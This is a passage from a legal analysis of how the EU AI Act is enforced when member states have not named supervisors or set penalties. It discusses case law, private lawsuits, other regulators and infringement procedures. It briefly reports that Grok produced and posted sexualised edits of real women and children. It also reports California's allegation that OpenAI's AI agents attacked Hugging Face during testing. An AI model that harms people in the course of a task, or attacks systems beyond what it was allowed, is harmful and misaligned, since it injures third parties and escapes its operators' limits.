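| No penalties until 1 March; breach ended in January | Probably not | It is settled that the new law cannot reach back; whether Article 99 is enough alone is arguable |
| No penalties until 1 March; breach continues after that date | Probably not, but it can fine conduct from 1 March | The fine from 1 March is settled; counting the earlier days is arguable |
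| Penalties in force since August; supervisor named on 1 March | Yes, within the limitation period | Largely settled, unless the national law ties the penalty to a named supervisor |

The last situation is best for enforcement but probably rare, because a state that puts the supervisor and the penalties in the same law is late with both. Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, so German authorities can punish breaches of the chatbot rule from the rule's first day. If parliament had taken a few weeks longer, breaches during those weeks probably could not have been fined. Denmark may never be able to fine breaches happening now, if the bill that lapsed in its March election also contained the penalties for the transparency duties.

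### Limitation periods

Even if a penalty existed at the time of the breach, the supervisor has to act before any limitation period expires. Article 99 doesn't set one for national authorities, so the time limit depends on national law and can differ between states.

The European Parliament and Council set a five-year limitation period for the AI Office in the Omnibus. It starts on the day of the breach or, if the breach is continuing or repeated, on the day it stops. If a state adopted the same rule, a company that stopped its breach on 31 January 2027 could still be punished until early 2032, and the period would never start for a company that never added the notice.

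An authority can often restart the limitation period by taking a formal step. The regulation in *SGS Belgium* set a four-year period, which began again whenever the authority notified the firm of an act relating to an investigation or legal proceedings. The false certificate was dated 4 November 1997, and the agency sent its penalty letter on 5 February 2002, three months too late if the period ran from the certificate's date. But the agency had sent SGS Belgium investigation reports in 1998 and a request for documents in April 1999, and the judges held that steps of this kind restart the period.

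During an enforcement vacuum there may be nobody to take such a step. If a state has a two-year limitation period and names its supervisor eighteen months after a breach ends, the supervisor has six months to learn of the breach, open a file and notify the company. A long delay can therefore make old breaches unpunishable even in a state that passed its penalties on time.

### The first six months of the prohibitions

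The prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025, but Article 99 did not apply until 2 August 2025. A company that ran a social scoring system that March and shut it down in June is in a better position than the chatbot maker that stopped in January 2027, because no supervisor can argue that Article 99 was the legal basis for a penalty. Its text had been in the Official Journal for almost a year, but a penalty provision that does not yet apply can hardly count as the law at the time.

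*SGS Belgium* suggests that a state could have introduced its own penalties in national law before EU law required them. If it did, an authority could still use them today. Without such penalties, a company that stopped the prohibited practice before August 2025 almost certainly cannot be fined under the AI Act. The practice was still illegal, however, and *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that affected people could ask a national court for an injunction.

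A company might also argue that it could not tell exactly what the bans covered. The Commission approved draft guidelines two days after the bans began, and said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, versions in all official EU languages have been available since 29 July 2025, four days before Article 99 began to apply. This argument might help in a borderline case, but it would not excuse an obvious case of social scoring, since the guidelines are not binding and the ban was in the Act itself.

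Whether conduct since 2 August 2025 can be punished later depends on the country. A state that had its penalties in force that day can, in principle, punish a prohibited practice that took place that autumn, even though the Act's surveillance powers did not start until August 2026. Germany's implementing law came almost eighteen months after the bans. A company there that stopped social scoring in spring 2026 has a good chance of avoiding an AI Act fine, unless a court accepts Article 99 as a sufficient basis for one. If a company was still running such a system in August, the authorities can fine it for the period since the law took effect, but fining it for the earlier months raises the same dispute as in the chatbot example.

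The new bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, so any state without a penalty law by then will have another such gap. This gap may protect offenders less than the first one did, because the Omnibus leaves prosecutors free to use ordinary criminal law against the same conduct. A person who makes child sexual abuse material with an AI system may well be committing a crime that long predates the AI Act.

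## Who can act when the supervisor cannot

Without a supervisor or penalties, nobody can fine the chatbot maker from the opening example, but somebody may still be able to stop it. The AI Act does not rule out lawsuits, and most of the older laws that apply to chatbots have their own authorities. How much this helps depends on who has been harmed and how. A rival company is in a fairly good position, while a customer with no measurable loss is in a poor one.

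### Complaints with no addressee

The European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be "an essential contribution" to enforcing the Act. People can complain under Article 85 even if the breach did not affect them, but only to a market surveillance authority. If a country has no such authority, no other national body has to accept the complaint, and the AI Office deals only with the models and systems it supervises.

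After the August 2025 deadline, 31 civil society organisations wrote to the Commission and the heads of government that people had no meaningful way to complain or seek redress without functioning authorities. In the letter, hosted by the digital rights group epicenter.works, they also claimed that the prohibitions could not be enforced at all, which overlooks the courts.

A Danish customer might get results by complaining abroad. Article 85 does not require complainants to live in the authority's country, so if the same chatbot is sold in Germany, the customer could complain to the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency could order changes only for the German market, but few companies would keep a separate Danish version without the notice. But the agency sets its own priorities and has little reason to put a Danish customer's complaint first.

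### Going to court instead

A person can rely on an EU rule in a national court if the rule has *direct effect*. The rule must be clear, precise and unconditional, so that a judge can apply it without waiting for anyone to fill in the details. The AI Act is a regulation, so its provisions can have direct effect against private companies as well as the state, whereas a directive can have it only against the state.

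In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that the Act's prohibitions have direct effect. According to *Boundaries Of AI* (2026), an article by the Belgian law firm Simont Braun, affected people could therefore ask national courts to enforce the bans even before the authorities were working. They could also ask for an interim injunction, a temporary order to stop the practice while the case is pending. The European Commission noted in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the Court of Justice can settle whether the prohibitions have direct effect, but the Commission's reading fits the preamble's aim of giving the early bans an effect in civil cases.

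A judge can order a company to stop even where national penalties are missing, but compensation is harder to obtain. The Act contains no express right to damages, as Paul, Weiss point out, so a victim has to find a claim in national law and prove a loss. National law also determines which court hears the case, who may bring it and who pays the costs. EU law requires only that states not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

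The Act's duties differ a lot in how easily a judge could apply them:

- **The chatbot rule** is probably precise enough. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A screenshot may be all the evidence a claimant needs. But the duty falls on the chatbot's provider, so a customer of the furniture shop would have to sue a software company with which they have no contract.
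- **The original prohibitions** are clear in their core and vague at the edges. One of the guidelines' examples of banned social scoring, as Simont Braun report it, is a labour agency that scores unemployed people using unrelated data such as their marital status. A judge could apply the ban to that, but the claimant would first have to find out which data the agency used.
- **The new ban on sexual imagery** covers two situations, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. A system intended to produce non-consensual intimate images is an easy case. For other systems, a claimant must show that such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and that the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The parties would need expert witnesses for that.
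- **The AI literacy duty** is probably too vague to sue on. Since the Omnibus, companies only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and a judge could hardly determine how much support is enough.

Many duties of general-purpose model providers would also be difficult to enforce through lawsuits, because they consist of giving documents to the AI Office or to other companies. The duty to publish a summary of the training data may be an exception, since a novelist or a newspaper might want to enforce it.

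Even where the rule is clear, an individual has little reason to go to court. The customer who sues over the chatbot can win, at best, an order to display a notice they no longer need. Companies and consumer organisations have better reasons to sue.

### Competitors

In the 1990s the Spanish company Muñoz sold a grape variety called Superior Seedless in the United Kingdom. A competitor, Frumar, sold grapes there as "White Seedless", "Suit" and "Coryn". EU regulations required the correct variety name on the package, and Muñoz complained several times to the British inspectorate that Frumar's grapes were really Superior Seedless, but the inspectorate did nothing. Muñoz then sued, and the High Court in London found that Frumar had broken the rules but that Muñoz had no right to sue over it.

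On appeal, the question reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in Muñoz's favour in *Case C-253/00* (2002). The court reasoned that EU regulations by their nature give individuals rights that national courts must protect. The grape standards were meant to secure fair competition and would not be fully effective unless one trader could enforce them against another. The court also saw such lawsuits as a supplement to the authorities' work, particularly for practices that are hard to detect.

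Britain had an inspectorate with the necessary powers, and the judges still thought private lawsuits were needed. The case for such lawsuits is stronger in an enforcement vacuum, where the state has no authority at all. If one chatbot maker displays the notice and loses sales to a rival whose customers believe they are talking to a person, the honest company is in much the same position as Muñoz.

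It is less certain that the ruling covers the whole AI Act. The Commission argued in *Muñoz* that the answer should depend on the regulation, and the judges looked closely at the purpose of the grape standards. The AI Act is meant to improve the internal market, but also to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A competitor's claim over the chatbot rule would follow *Muñoz* closely, while a private person's claim over social scoring would require the judges to extend the ruling. A defendant could also cite Recital 170 in the Act's preamble, where the legislators assumed that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". This may mean that they did not intend to create new ones.

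Competitors may have an easier route through national laws against unfair competition. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, a German pharmacist sued another who sold medicines through Amazon. The claimant argued that the seller processed customers' health data without valid consent, and that this breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was also an unfair commercial practice. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* explains that the GDPR lets the people whose data is at stake complain or sue, and that the German court asked whether this ruled out lawsuits by competitors. The Court of Justice held that it did not. According to a summary on LexBlog, the judges found that the legislators had not meant to exclude such lawsuits, and that a competitor's injunction could be particularly effective because it can prevent many infringements at once.

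*Lindenapotheke* only allows states to let competitors sue, whereas *Muñoz* requires them to do so for the rules it covers. A company in Germany, where competitors routinely sue each other over breaches of market rules, can therefore use *Lindenapotheke* more easily than one in a country without that tradition. The AI Act seems at least as open to such claims as the GDPR, because the right to complain in Article 85 is "without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies".

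All this depends on a competitor being willing to sue. If every company in a market leaves out the notice, none of them will want a judge to look at the rule. A welfare office or police force that breaks the Act also has no obvious competitor.

### Consumer organisations and damages

Consumer organisations can fill part of that gap. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of listed EU laws, and the AI Act is on that list. An organisation that asks for an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. For the chatbot rule, such an injunction is probably the best substitute for a supervisor, because the organisation needs no inside information and one order protects every customer.

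The directive covers traders that harm consumers' collective interests, so it does not help against a public authority and may not help a rejected job applicant. An organisation can also ask for compensation, but only where EU or national law already entitles the consumers to it.

The EU had planned to make such claims easier. In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. These rules would have helped victims with the two things they find hardest to prove, the breach and its causal link to the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

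The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, partly fills this gap. It treats software as a product and has its own rules on disclosing evidence and presuming defects. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so someone whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job cannot claim compensation under it.

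### Suing the state

Since the state broke EU law by not appointing a supervisor, a victim might seek compensation from the state. Such claims go back to *Francovich* (1991). Italy had failed to transpose a directive that guaranteed employees' unpaid wages if their employer became insolvent, and workers at bankrupt firms got nothing. The Court of Justice held that Italy had to compensate them. Under the test as later rulings have refined it, a claimant must show that the rule was meant to give rights to individuals, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss.

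The breach should be easy to establish, because the deadline was clear and a state must appoint a body, though it can choose which one. In cases about directives, the judges have treated a failure to take any measures by the deadline as serious in itself.

The other two conditions are much harder to meet, as *Peter Paul* (C-222/02, 2004) shows. Peter Paul and two other savers lost money when a small German bank collapsed in 1997. Because Germany was late in transposing a directive that guaranteed deposits up to 20,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro), a German court awarded them compensation up to that amount. They also claimed the rest of their deposits, arguing that the German banking supervisor had supervised the bank badly. Under German law, the supervisor acted only in the public interest and owed individual savers nothing. The Court of Justice accepted this rule because the EU's banking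 directives required states to supervise banks, partly to protect savers, but did not give savers a right to have the supervisor act in their interest.

Article 70 of the AI Act tells states to appoint authorities and fund them, but mentions nothing an individual can demand. In this respect it looks more like the rules on banking supervision than the deposit guarantee. The EU Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2022, when it held that the EU's air quality limits did not entitle a Paris resident to compensation from the state for illness he blamed on polluted air, even though the limits exist to protect people's health.

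A claimant's best argument is that Article 85 gives people a right to complain, which is useless in a state without an authority. The savers in *Peter Paul* had no comparable right, and a court might accept this one as an individual right under *Francovich*. But Article 85 entitles people only to have their complaint taken into account, so the claimant would still have to prove that a supervisor would have investigated, found a breach and stopped it before the loss occurred, which will be impossible for most people.

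Companies may eventually have better claims than consumers. If a manufacturer loses a contract because no notified body in its country can certify its product, it can calculate the loss. The state would reply that the manufacturer could have used a notified body abroad, and in any case the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

### Other regulators and the Grok images

Authorities that enforce other laws can often act against the same conduct. In early 2026, a year after the AI Act's prohibitions began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Data protection authorities had already dealt with some of the same practices under the GDPR. In 2024, for example, the Dutch authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million over a facial recognition database built from photos scraped off the internet,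 a practice the Act now bans.

The biggest test involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly.

French ministers reported the images to the Paris prosecutor on 2 January 2026. On 8 January the Commission ordered X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the UK's Online Safety Act on 12 January. By then X had limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

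The formal cases in the EU came later. On 26 January the Commission opened proceedings under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before introducing them. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of the prosecutor's criminal investigation. The Irish data protection authority, which supervises X in the EU, opened an inquiry under the GDPR on 17 February.

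The authorities therefore had plenty of law to work with, and X changed the product within about three weeks, before any of them had reached a decision. The AI Act played almost no part:

- The Act did not yet ban systems that produce such images.
- The duty to label deepfakes had not started, and a label would have been little comfort to the women in the pictures.
- xAI already had duties as a provider of general-purpose models, at least for models released since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them had not started. Neither had the Act's market surveillance powers over AI systems.

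The gaps came from the Act's content and timetable and had very little to do with missing national authorities. The same case would now go to the AI Office, because Grok is embedded in a very large online platform. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the assessment would start with the risk assessments and audits that X must produce under the DSA.

The substitutes worked unusually well in the Grok case because Grok was on a huge platform, the images were public, and politicians were furious. But under the AI Act, a small "nudification" app built on somebody else's model falls to a national authority, if there is one, and the DSA's risk assessment rules for the largest platforms don't apply to it. A victim would have to rely on the police, the data protection authority or a civil court. According to the recitals, the new ban doesn't affect people's remedies under national law for protecting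 their image, privacy and dignity.

The national consumer protection authority is probably the closest substitute when a chatbot passes itself off as human. EU law prohibits misleading commercial practices, but the authority would normally have to show that the deception was likely to affect an average customer's decision. The AI Act requires notice that the customer is dealing with an AI, whether or not this would change anyone's decision.

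### California's suit against OpenAI

A general law enforcer can investigate and sue AI companies, as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has done. He opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 over the Grok images, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI after its AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July.

The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither written for AI. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the core of the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public bodies act against public nuisances, which traditionally include problems such as pollution and blocked roads. Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models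 without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about how carefully it tested them. The court has yet to decide these allegations.

Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harm from ChatGPT. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

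An attorney general can act before an AI authority is set up. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit followed less than two months later, but it has only just begun and could easily last for years.

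The suit also shows that a general enforcer lacks some of a dedicated supervisor's advantages. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A market surveillance authority has specific rights of access under the AI Act, although a company can obstruct that authority too. In a nuisance case, a judge has to decide how much safety is enough, mostly after something has gone wrong, whereas a supervisor can check a company against duties that legislators have already set out.

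### Equality bodies and other rights authorities

Every member state has listed equality bodies and other fundamental rights authorities, which exist even in countries with no AI supervisor. Article 77 gives them certain powers over AI.

In the original text, reproduced by Prighter, authorities protecting fundamental rights could request the documentation that the Act requires on the high-risk systems in Annex III, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. If the documents did not show whether someone's rights had been infringed, the rights authorities could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system, under a paragraph reproduced in Springlex's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*.

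The Omnibus made the rights bodies, a possible substitute for the supervisor, depend on the supervisor for information. Under the amended *Article 77*, they request and obtain it "from the relevant market surveillance authority". The legislators wanted closer cooperation, and the recitals call on the authority to respond without undue delay. But in a country with no such authority, an equality body that suspects a hiring system of discriminating against women has nobody to ask for the information.

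This matters little for now, because providers of high-risk systems do not have to produce most of the documentation until December 2027. The rights bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to demand information directly from companies. An equality body with strong powers under discrimination law can still investigate the hiring system, but one with weak powers may have to wait for its government to appoint the AI supervisor.

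## How the Commission can make a state appoint a regulator

The European Commission can press Austria or Greece to appoint an AI supervisor, but it cannot appoint one itself. Its strongest means of pressure is the infringement procedure, in which it takes the state to the EU's Court of Justice. Another member state could also sue, but states almost never sue each other. Citizens and companies cannot force the Commission to act, because the Court has held since *Star Fruit* (1989) that the Commission may choose whether to open a case.

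### From the first letter to a fine

Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union govern the procedure. Scheppele (2023), in *Treaties Without a Guardian*, describes Article 258 as the Commission's key tool and the penalty payments under Article 260 as its backup. For a state that has named no AI authority, the full course would be:

1. **Letter of formal notice.** The Commission sets out the suspected breach and gives the government time to answer, normally two months.
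2. **Reasoned opinion.** If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission formally states that the government is breaking EU law and sets another deadline, again normally two months.
3. **Referral.** The Commission sues the state in the Court of Justice.
4. **First judgment.** The Court declares whether the state has broken EU law. If it has, the state must put things right.
5. **Second letter and second referral.** If the state does not comply with the judgment, the Commission sends a new letter of formal notice and can then go back to the Court.
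6. **Second judgment.** The Court can now order the state to pay a lump sum, a penalty for each further day of delay, or both.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities* calls the second lawsuit an action for "twofold failure to fulfil obligations".

The two-month deadlines bind only the state. The Commission can let years pass between steps, or repeat one. The European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) lists letters to Sweden about air traffic management from July 2023, June 2024 and July 2026. A case can also run for seven years without a fine, as the same document shows for Belgium, where the Commission has had a case open since 2019 over public authorities that pay their suppliers late. The Court ruled against Belgium in June 2025, and in July 2026 the Commission sent the first letter of the second round because the Walloon region was still paying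 late.

### Why a missing AI authority costs a state so little

Article 260(3) of the Treaty lets the Commission ask for a fine in its first lawsuit against a state that fails to notify the measures transposing a directive, and the Court can impose the fine in its first judgment. The Treaty has no equivalent for a state that fails to name an authority under a regulation.

The Commission used this shortcut to enforce the Whistleblower Directive, which requires states, among other things, to set up independent authorities that receive reports of wrongdoing. States had to transpose the directive by 17 December 2021, and on 6 March 2025 the Court fined five that had missed the deadline. Germany had to pay €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 and Luxembourg €375,000. Estonia also faced €1,500 for each further day of delay. Germany passed its law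 only after the Commission had decided to sue, and it was fined for the delay even though the law had been in force since July 2023.

By contrast, the Commission's lawsuit against Spain concerns the DSA, which is a regulation. Spain had named an authority to supervise online platforms but had neither given it the necessary powers nor laid down penalties. The Spanish authorities do not dispute this. Yet the Commission asks only for a declaration that Spain broke the law and an order to pay the legal costs, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-841/25* (2026).

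A government in the same position under the AI Act can therefore lose the first case, appoint its authority soon afterwards, and pay only legal costs. It risks a fine only if it fails to comply with the judgment. By contrast, a state that fails to adopt the national measures required by a directive can be fined in the first case. The Treaty's drafters probably saw no need to extend this to regulations, since they apply without national laws, but the AI Act relies on national measures much as a directive does.

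A declaration embarrasses the government and would help somebody who sues the state for compensation, because a breach that continues after a judgment counts as sufficiently serious. However, showing that the breach is serious enough was already the easier part of such a claim.

The Court may still declare a state in breach if the state appoints an authority at the last minute, because the Court looks at the situation on the day the deadline in the reasoned opinion ran out. For Spain, that day was 16 February 2025. In practice, the Commission often drops a case once the state complies.

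### How long it has taken under other laws

The deadlines in this table are for transposing the two directives, for naming authorities under the DSA and the deforestation regulation, and for notifying penalties and related powers under DORA, a regulation on the resilience of banks' and insurers' IT systems.

| Law | Deadline | First letters | Referral to the Court | Outcome by early December 2026 |
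|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Directive | 17 December 2021 | January 2022 (6 weeks later) | February 2023 | Fines for five states in March 2025 |
| NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity | 17 October 2024 | 28 November 2024 (6 weeks) | 8 July 2026, four states | Pending, with fines requested |
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | 24 April 2024 (10 weeks) | 7 May 2025, five states | Apparently no judgment yet |
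| DORA | 17 January 2025 | 8 July 2026 (almost 18 months) | None | At the letter stage when last reported |
| Deforestation Regulation | 30 December 2023 | 19 November 2026 (almost 35 months) | None | States have until January 2027 to reply |

For directives, the first letter is almost routine. The Commission checks which governments have notified their national laws and writes to the rest. In September 2026 it sent such letters to nearly all member states over several directives whose deadlines had recently passed, including letters to 18 states over electricity rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

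These letters seem to work fairly well. After the deadline for a directive on intelligent transport systems passed in December 2025, the Commission wrote to 20 states in January. By July, ten had notified their laws, and the Commission sent reasoned opinions to the other ten. Some of the states that notified would no doubt have done so without a letter, since their bills were already under way.

The later steps are slower even for directives. The Commission sent reasoned opinions over NIS2 in May 2025 but took another fourteen months to refer Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court. It has asked the Court to impose a lump sum and daily penalties that run until each state has fully transposed the directive.

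Regulations have no comparable routine, and the time to the first letter varies from ten weeks to almost three years. There is no obvious technical reason for this. Under the AI Act, states also have to notify the Commission of their authorities and penalty rules, so it can see who is late.

#### The Digital Services Act

The DSA is the best precedent for the AI Act because it also splits supervision between the Commission and national authorities. Each state had to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator and give it powers. The Commission sent its first letters to six states in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia to designate*, 2024). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not named a coordinator, while Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Portugal had named one without giving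 it the powers it needed.

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission referred five states to the Court in May 2025. Estonia and Slovakia were no longer on the list, presumably because they had complied. Poland still had no coordinator. The Czech Republic, Cyprus, Portugal and a newcomer to the list, Spain, had coordinators without sufficient powers, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. So within a year, two of the three states that had not named an authority had dropped off the list, but none of the three that had named one without empowering it had done so. Six states are too few to prove anything, but a government can plausibly name a body faster than it can get a law through parliament.

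The Commission can also take months to file a lawsuit after announcing a referral in a press release. In Spain's case, it sent its letter in July 2024 and its reasoned opinion that December, and announced the referral on 7 May 2025. It did not sue until 17 December 2025, seven months after the announcement and 22 months after the deadline.

Poland reacted fastest, at least formally. Six days after the referral, the government passed a resolution making the head of the telecoms regulator UKE its temporary coordinator. UKE's *Digital Services Coordinator* explains that the role is limited to the tasks listed in that resolution. Full powers required a law, which President Karol Nawrocki vetoed in January 2026. The Commission could only urge Poland to adopt the law and point out that the case was already before the Court (Polskie Radio (2026)). The procedure puts pressure on a state as a whole,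 but by then the main obstacle was the president's veto rather than the government.

#### Deforestation, banks and explosives

Under the deforestation regulation, national authorities check that goods such as coffee and rubber do not come from recently cleared forest. The Commission sent letters to Greece, Malta and Poland because they had not designated authorities or had not told the Commission about them, according to its explanation reproduced in EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). It also sent one to Bulgaria, which had designated authorities for every commodity except rubber.

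The Bulgarian case shows that the Commission can check designations task by task and is willing to open a case over a single missing designation. A state like Denmark, which appears to have an AI authority but none with power over chatbots, could face a similar case.

The delay of almost three years is less encouraging, but it happened partly because the EU twice postponed companies' duties under the regulation, which left the missing authorities with little to enforce during that time.

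That excuse isn't available for DORA, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. When the Commission wrote to Spain, France and Latvia in July 2026, they had still not notified it of all their rules on penalties and the related powers. In the same package, the Commission opened a case against Bulgaria under a 2019 regulation on chemicals that people can use to make bombs at home. Among other failings, Bulgaria had not designated the authority responsible for implementing the regulation. Such a gap can last for years, so the Commission won't necessarily send a letter quickly just because a subject is important.

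### What the Commission has done about the AI Act

Five weeks before the August 2025 deadline, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, sent all the member states a letter, described in the covering email as a "courtesy reminder". The letter is public because the Estonian justice and digital ministry keeps an open register of its correspondence.

The European Commission's letter *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) asked each government to provide, by 2 August, a list of its authorities and their tasks, a report on their money and staff, and its rules on penalties. An annex asked for more detail, such as how notifying authorities avoided conflicts of interest and what legal powers market surveillance authorities had. The Commission evidently expected some states to be late, since it asked any state whose law was unfinished for the expected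 adoption date and anything in its political situation that might affect it. The letter does not mention the infringement procedure.

*EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a news report from the last week before the deadline, describes these requests as growing pressure on governments. The Commission warned on its website that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against states that missed the date. In April 2026 the same page still carried this warning, above a list of contact points with 19 blank entries.

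The 31 civil society organisations that wrote to the Commission after the deadline asked it to use its oversight powers to make states pass their laws and fund their authorities. EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025) dates the appeal to 23 September 2025. The appeal also blamed the Commission for part of the delay. According to the copy hosted by epicenter.works, governments feared that their work would be wasted if the EU postponed or amended the Act, and the Commission's failure to respond to Hungary's use of biometric surveillance made them more hesitant.

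The organisations name no government that held back for this reason, but their argument points to a difficulty for the Commission. Two months later it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and it would have been awkward to sue governments for not appointing authorities while asking them to vote for the postponement.

The Commission does not appear to have opened any cases over Article 70 so far. The digital section of its July 2026 package, published 25 days before the chatbot rule began to apply, contains only the NIS2 referrals. These packages list only key decisions, so the Commission could have sent a letter without announcing it. But it publicised its first letters under the DSA, and it would have good reason to publicise these too, since publicity puts more pressure on a government.

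How long might a first letter take? The intervals from the other regulations give a rough idea when counted from 2 August 2025:

| If the Commission moved as fast as under... | First letter over the AI Act |
|---|---|
| the Digital Services Act | October 2025 (already passed) |
| DORA | January 2027 |
| the Deforestation Regulation | June 2028 |

If the Commission sent its first letter in June 2028, the rules for AI in hiring, education and policing would already have applied for more than six months. If it then took about 17 months to file a lawsuit, as it did with Spain, and the Court took two years, as in the whistleblower cases, the first judgment would come in late 2031 and would not include a fine.

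This is only an illustration, and probably a pessimistic one. The chatbot and deepfake rules already apply, so the Commission has more reason to act than it had over deforestation. But the AI Omnibus has made action somewhat less urgent by postponing the high-risk rules, much as the EU postponed the deforestation duties. The DORA interval seems the better guess of the two, but even that would mean a judgment around the middle of 2030 for a state that still had not appointed a regulator.

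### Fewer cases than before

The political scientists Kelemen and Pavone argue in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2022) that the Commission has become much more reluctant to use the procedure in general. Between 2004 and 2018, the number of cases it opened fell by 67% and the number it referred to the Court fell by 87%, although the EU had gained members. *Enforcement of EU law has become an afterthought* (2025), a press column that discusses their work, reports that enforcement of single-market rules has fallen by 75% since 2011 and doubts that this is simply because states break fewer rules.

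Kelemen and Pavone's explanation is political. The Commission both proposes and enforces EU laws, and it needs national governments to adopt its proposals. Drawing on interviews and the infringement statistics, Kelemen and Pavone argue that the Commission's leaders came to fear losing this support if they sued governments, and so chose dialogue over enforcement. They call this "forbearance", meaning deliberately enforcing less than one could.

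Hofmann, another political scientist, finds that infringement judgments have dropped to numbers last seen in the 1980s, when the EU was much smaller. Over the same period, enforcement through national courts has grown strongly, and he argues that the Commission has encouraged this. If he is right, the EU increasingly expects lawsuits by competitors and consumer organisations to help enforce its laws, even where authorities exist.

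Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, question whether the Commission has loosened its control, and whether its double role as a political and a technical body is the main weakness of the system. Condinanzi coordinated the Italian office that resolves infringement cases, so he knows the procedure first-hand, but from working for a government that has to defend itself. Lyall (2018) is closer to Kelemen and Pavone. The Commission has to choose among far more breaches than it can pursue, and he describes several important cases in which it had strong political incentives to open proceedings.

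The Commission says cooperation is the fastest way to enforce EU law. In the first seven months of 2025 it started 168 "pre-infringement dialogues", informal exchanges with a government before any formal letter, and says that two-thirds of the dialogues it closed had solved the problem. It also opened 373 infringement cases in those months and closed almost as many (European Commission). Over the whole of 2025 it opened 552 cases and referred 71 to the Court (Bonini 2026, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures*). Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner who presented these figures, told the European Parliament that "decisive action is required" when cooperation fails.

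These numbers show that the Commission settles many disputes without a judge. They don't show that it does so faster than it would by opening formal proceedings, because nobody knows how quickly the same governments would have given in to those. They also don't refute Kelemen and Pavone, who argue that the Commission has political reasons to prefer dialogue even when it fails, not that it always fails.

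For the AI Act, dialogue and enforcement overlap, because a letter of formal notice invites the state to reply and does not commit the Commission to further action. Two recent cases in Slovakia show how much such a letter can achieve. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case over a law that would have dissolved the country's whistleblower protection office, and parliament repealed the law before it could take effect. In April the Commission objected to higher diesel prices for drivers of foreign-registered cars, and Slovakia changed its rules a week later.

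In both cases, however, Slovakia only had to undo something it had just done, whereas a government without an AI supervisor still has to set one up. A letter would probably move the bill up the parliamentary agenda, but even a cooperative government would need months to pass it.

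## What happened when data protection authorities were late or underfunded

The closest precedent for the AI Act's late supervisors is the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Like the AI Act, it is a regulation that relies mostly on national authorities, and several states were late in passing the laws those authorities needed.

When the GDPR took effect, however, most states already had a data protection authority under older EU law, so the gaps were mainly in powers and resources. The GDPR also gives these authorities a list of powers directly, which let them do part of their work without a new national law. A country with no AI supervisor lacks both advantages, so a gap of the same length will probably do more damage under the AI Act.

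### Slovenia: inspections without GDPR fines

Slovenia was the last EU member state to pass a law implementing the GDPR. *Better Late Than Never* (Frantar and Gaj'ek, 2023) dates the first draft to 2017, but parliament did not adopt the law until 15 December 2022. It took effect on 26 January 2023, four years and eight months after the GDPR began to apply.

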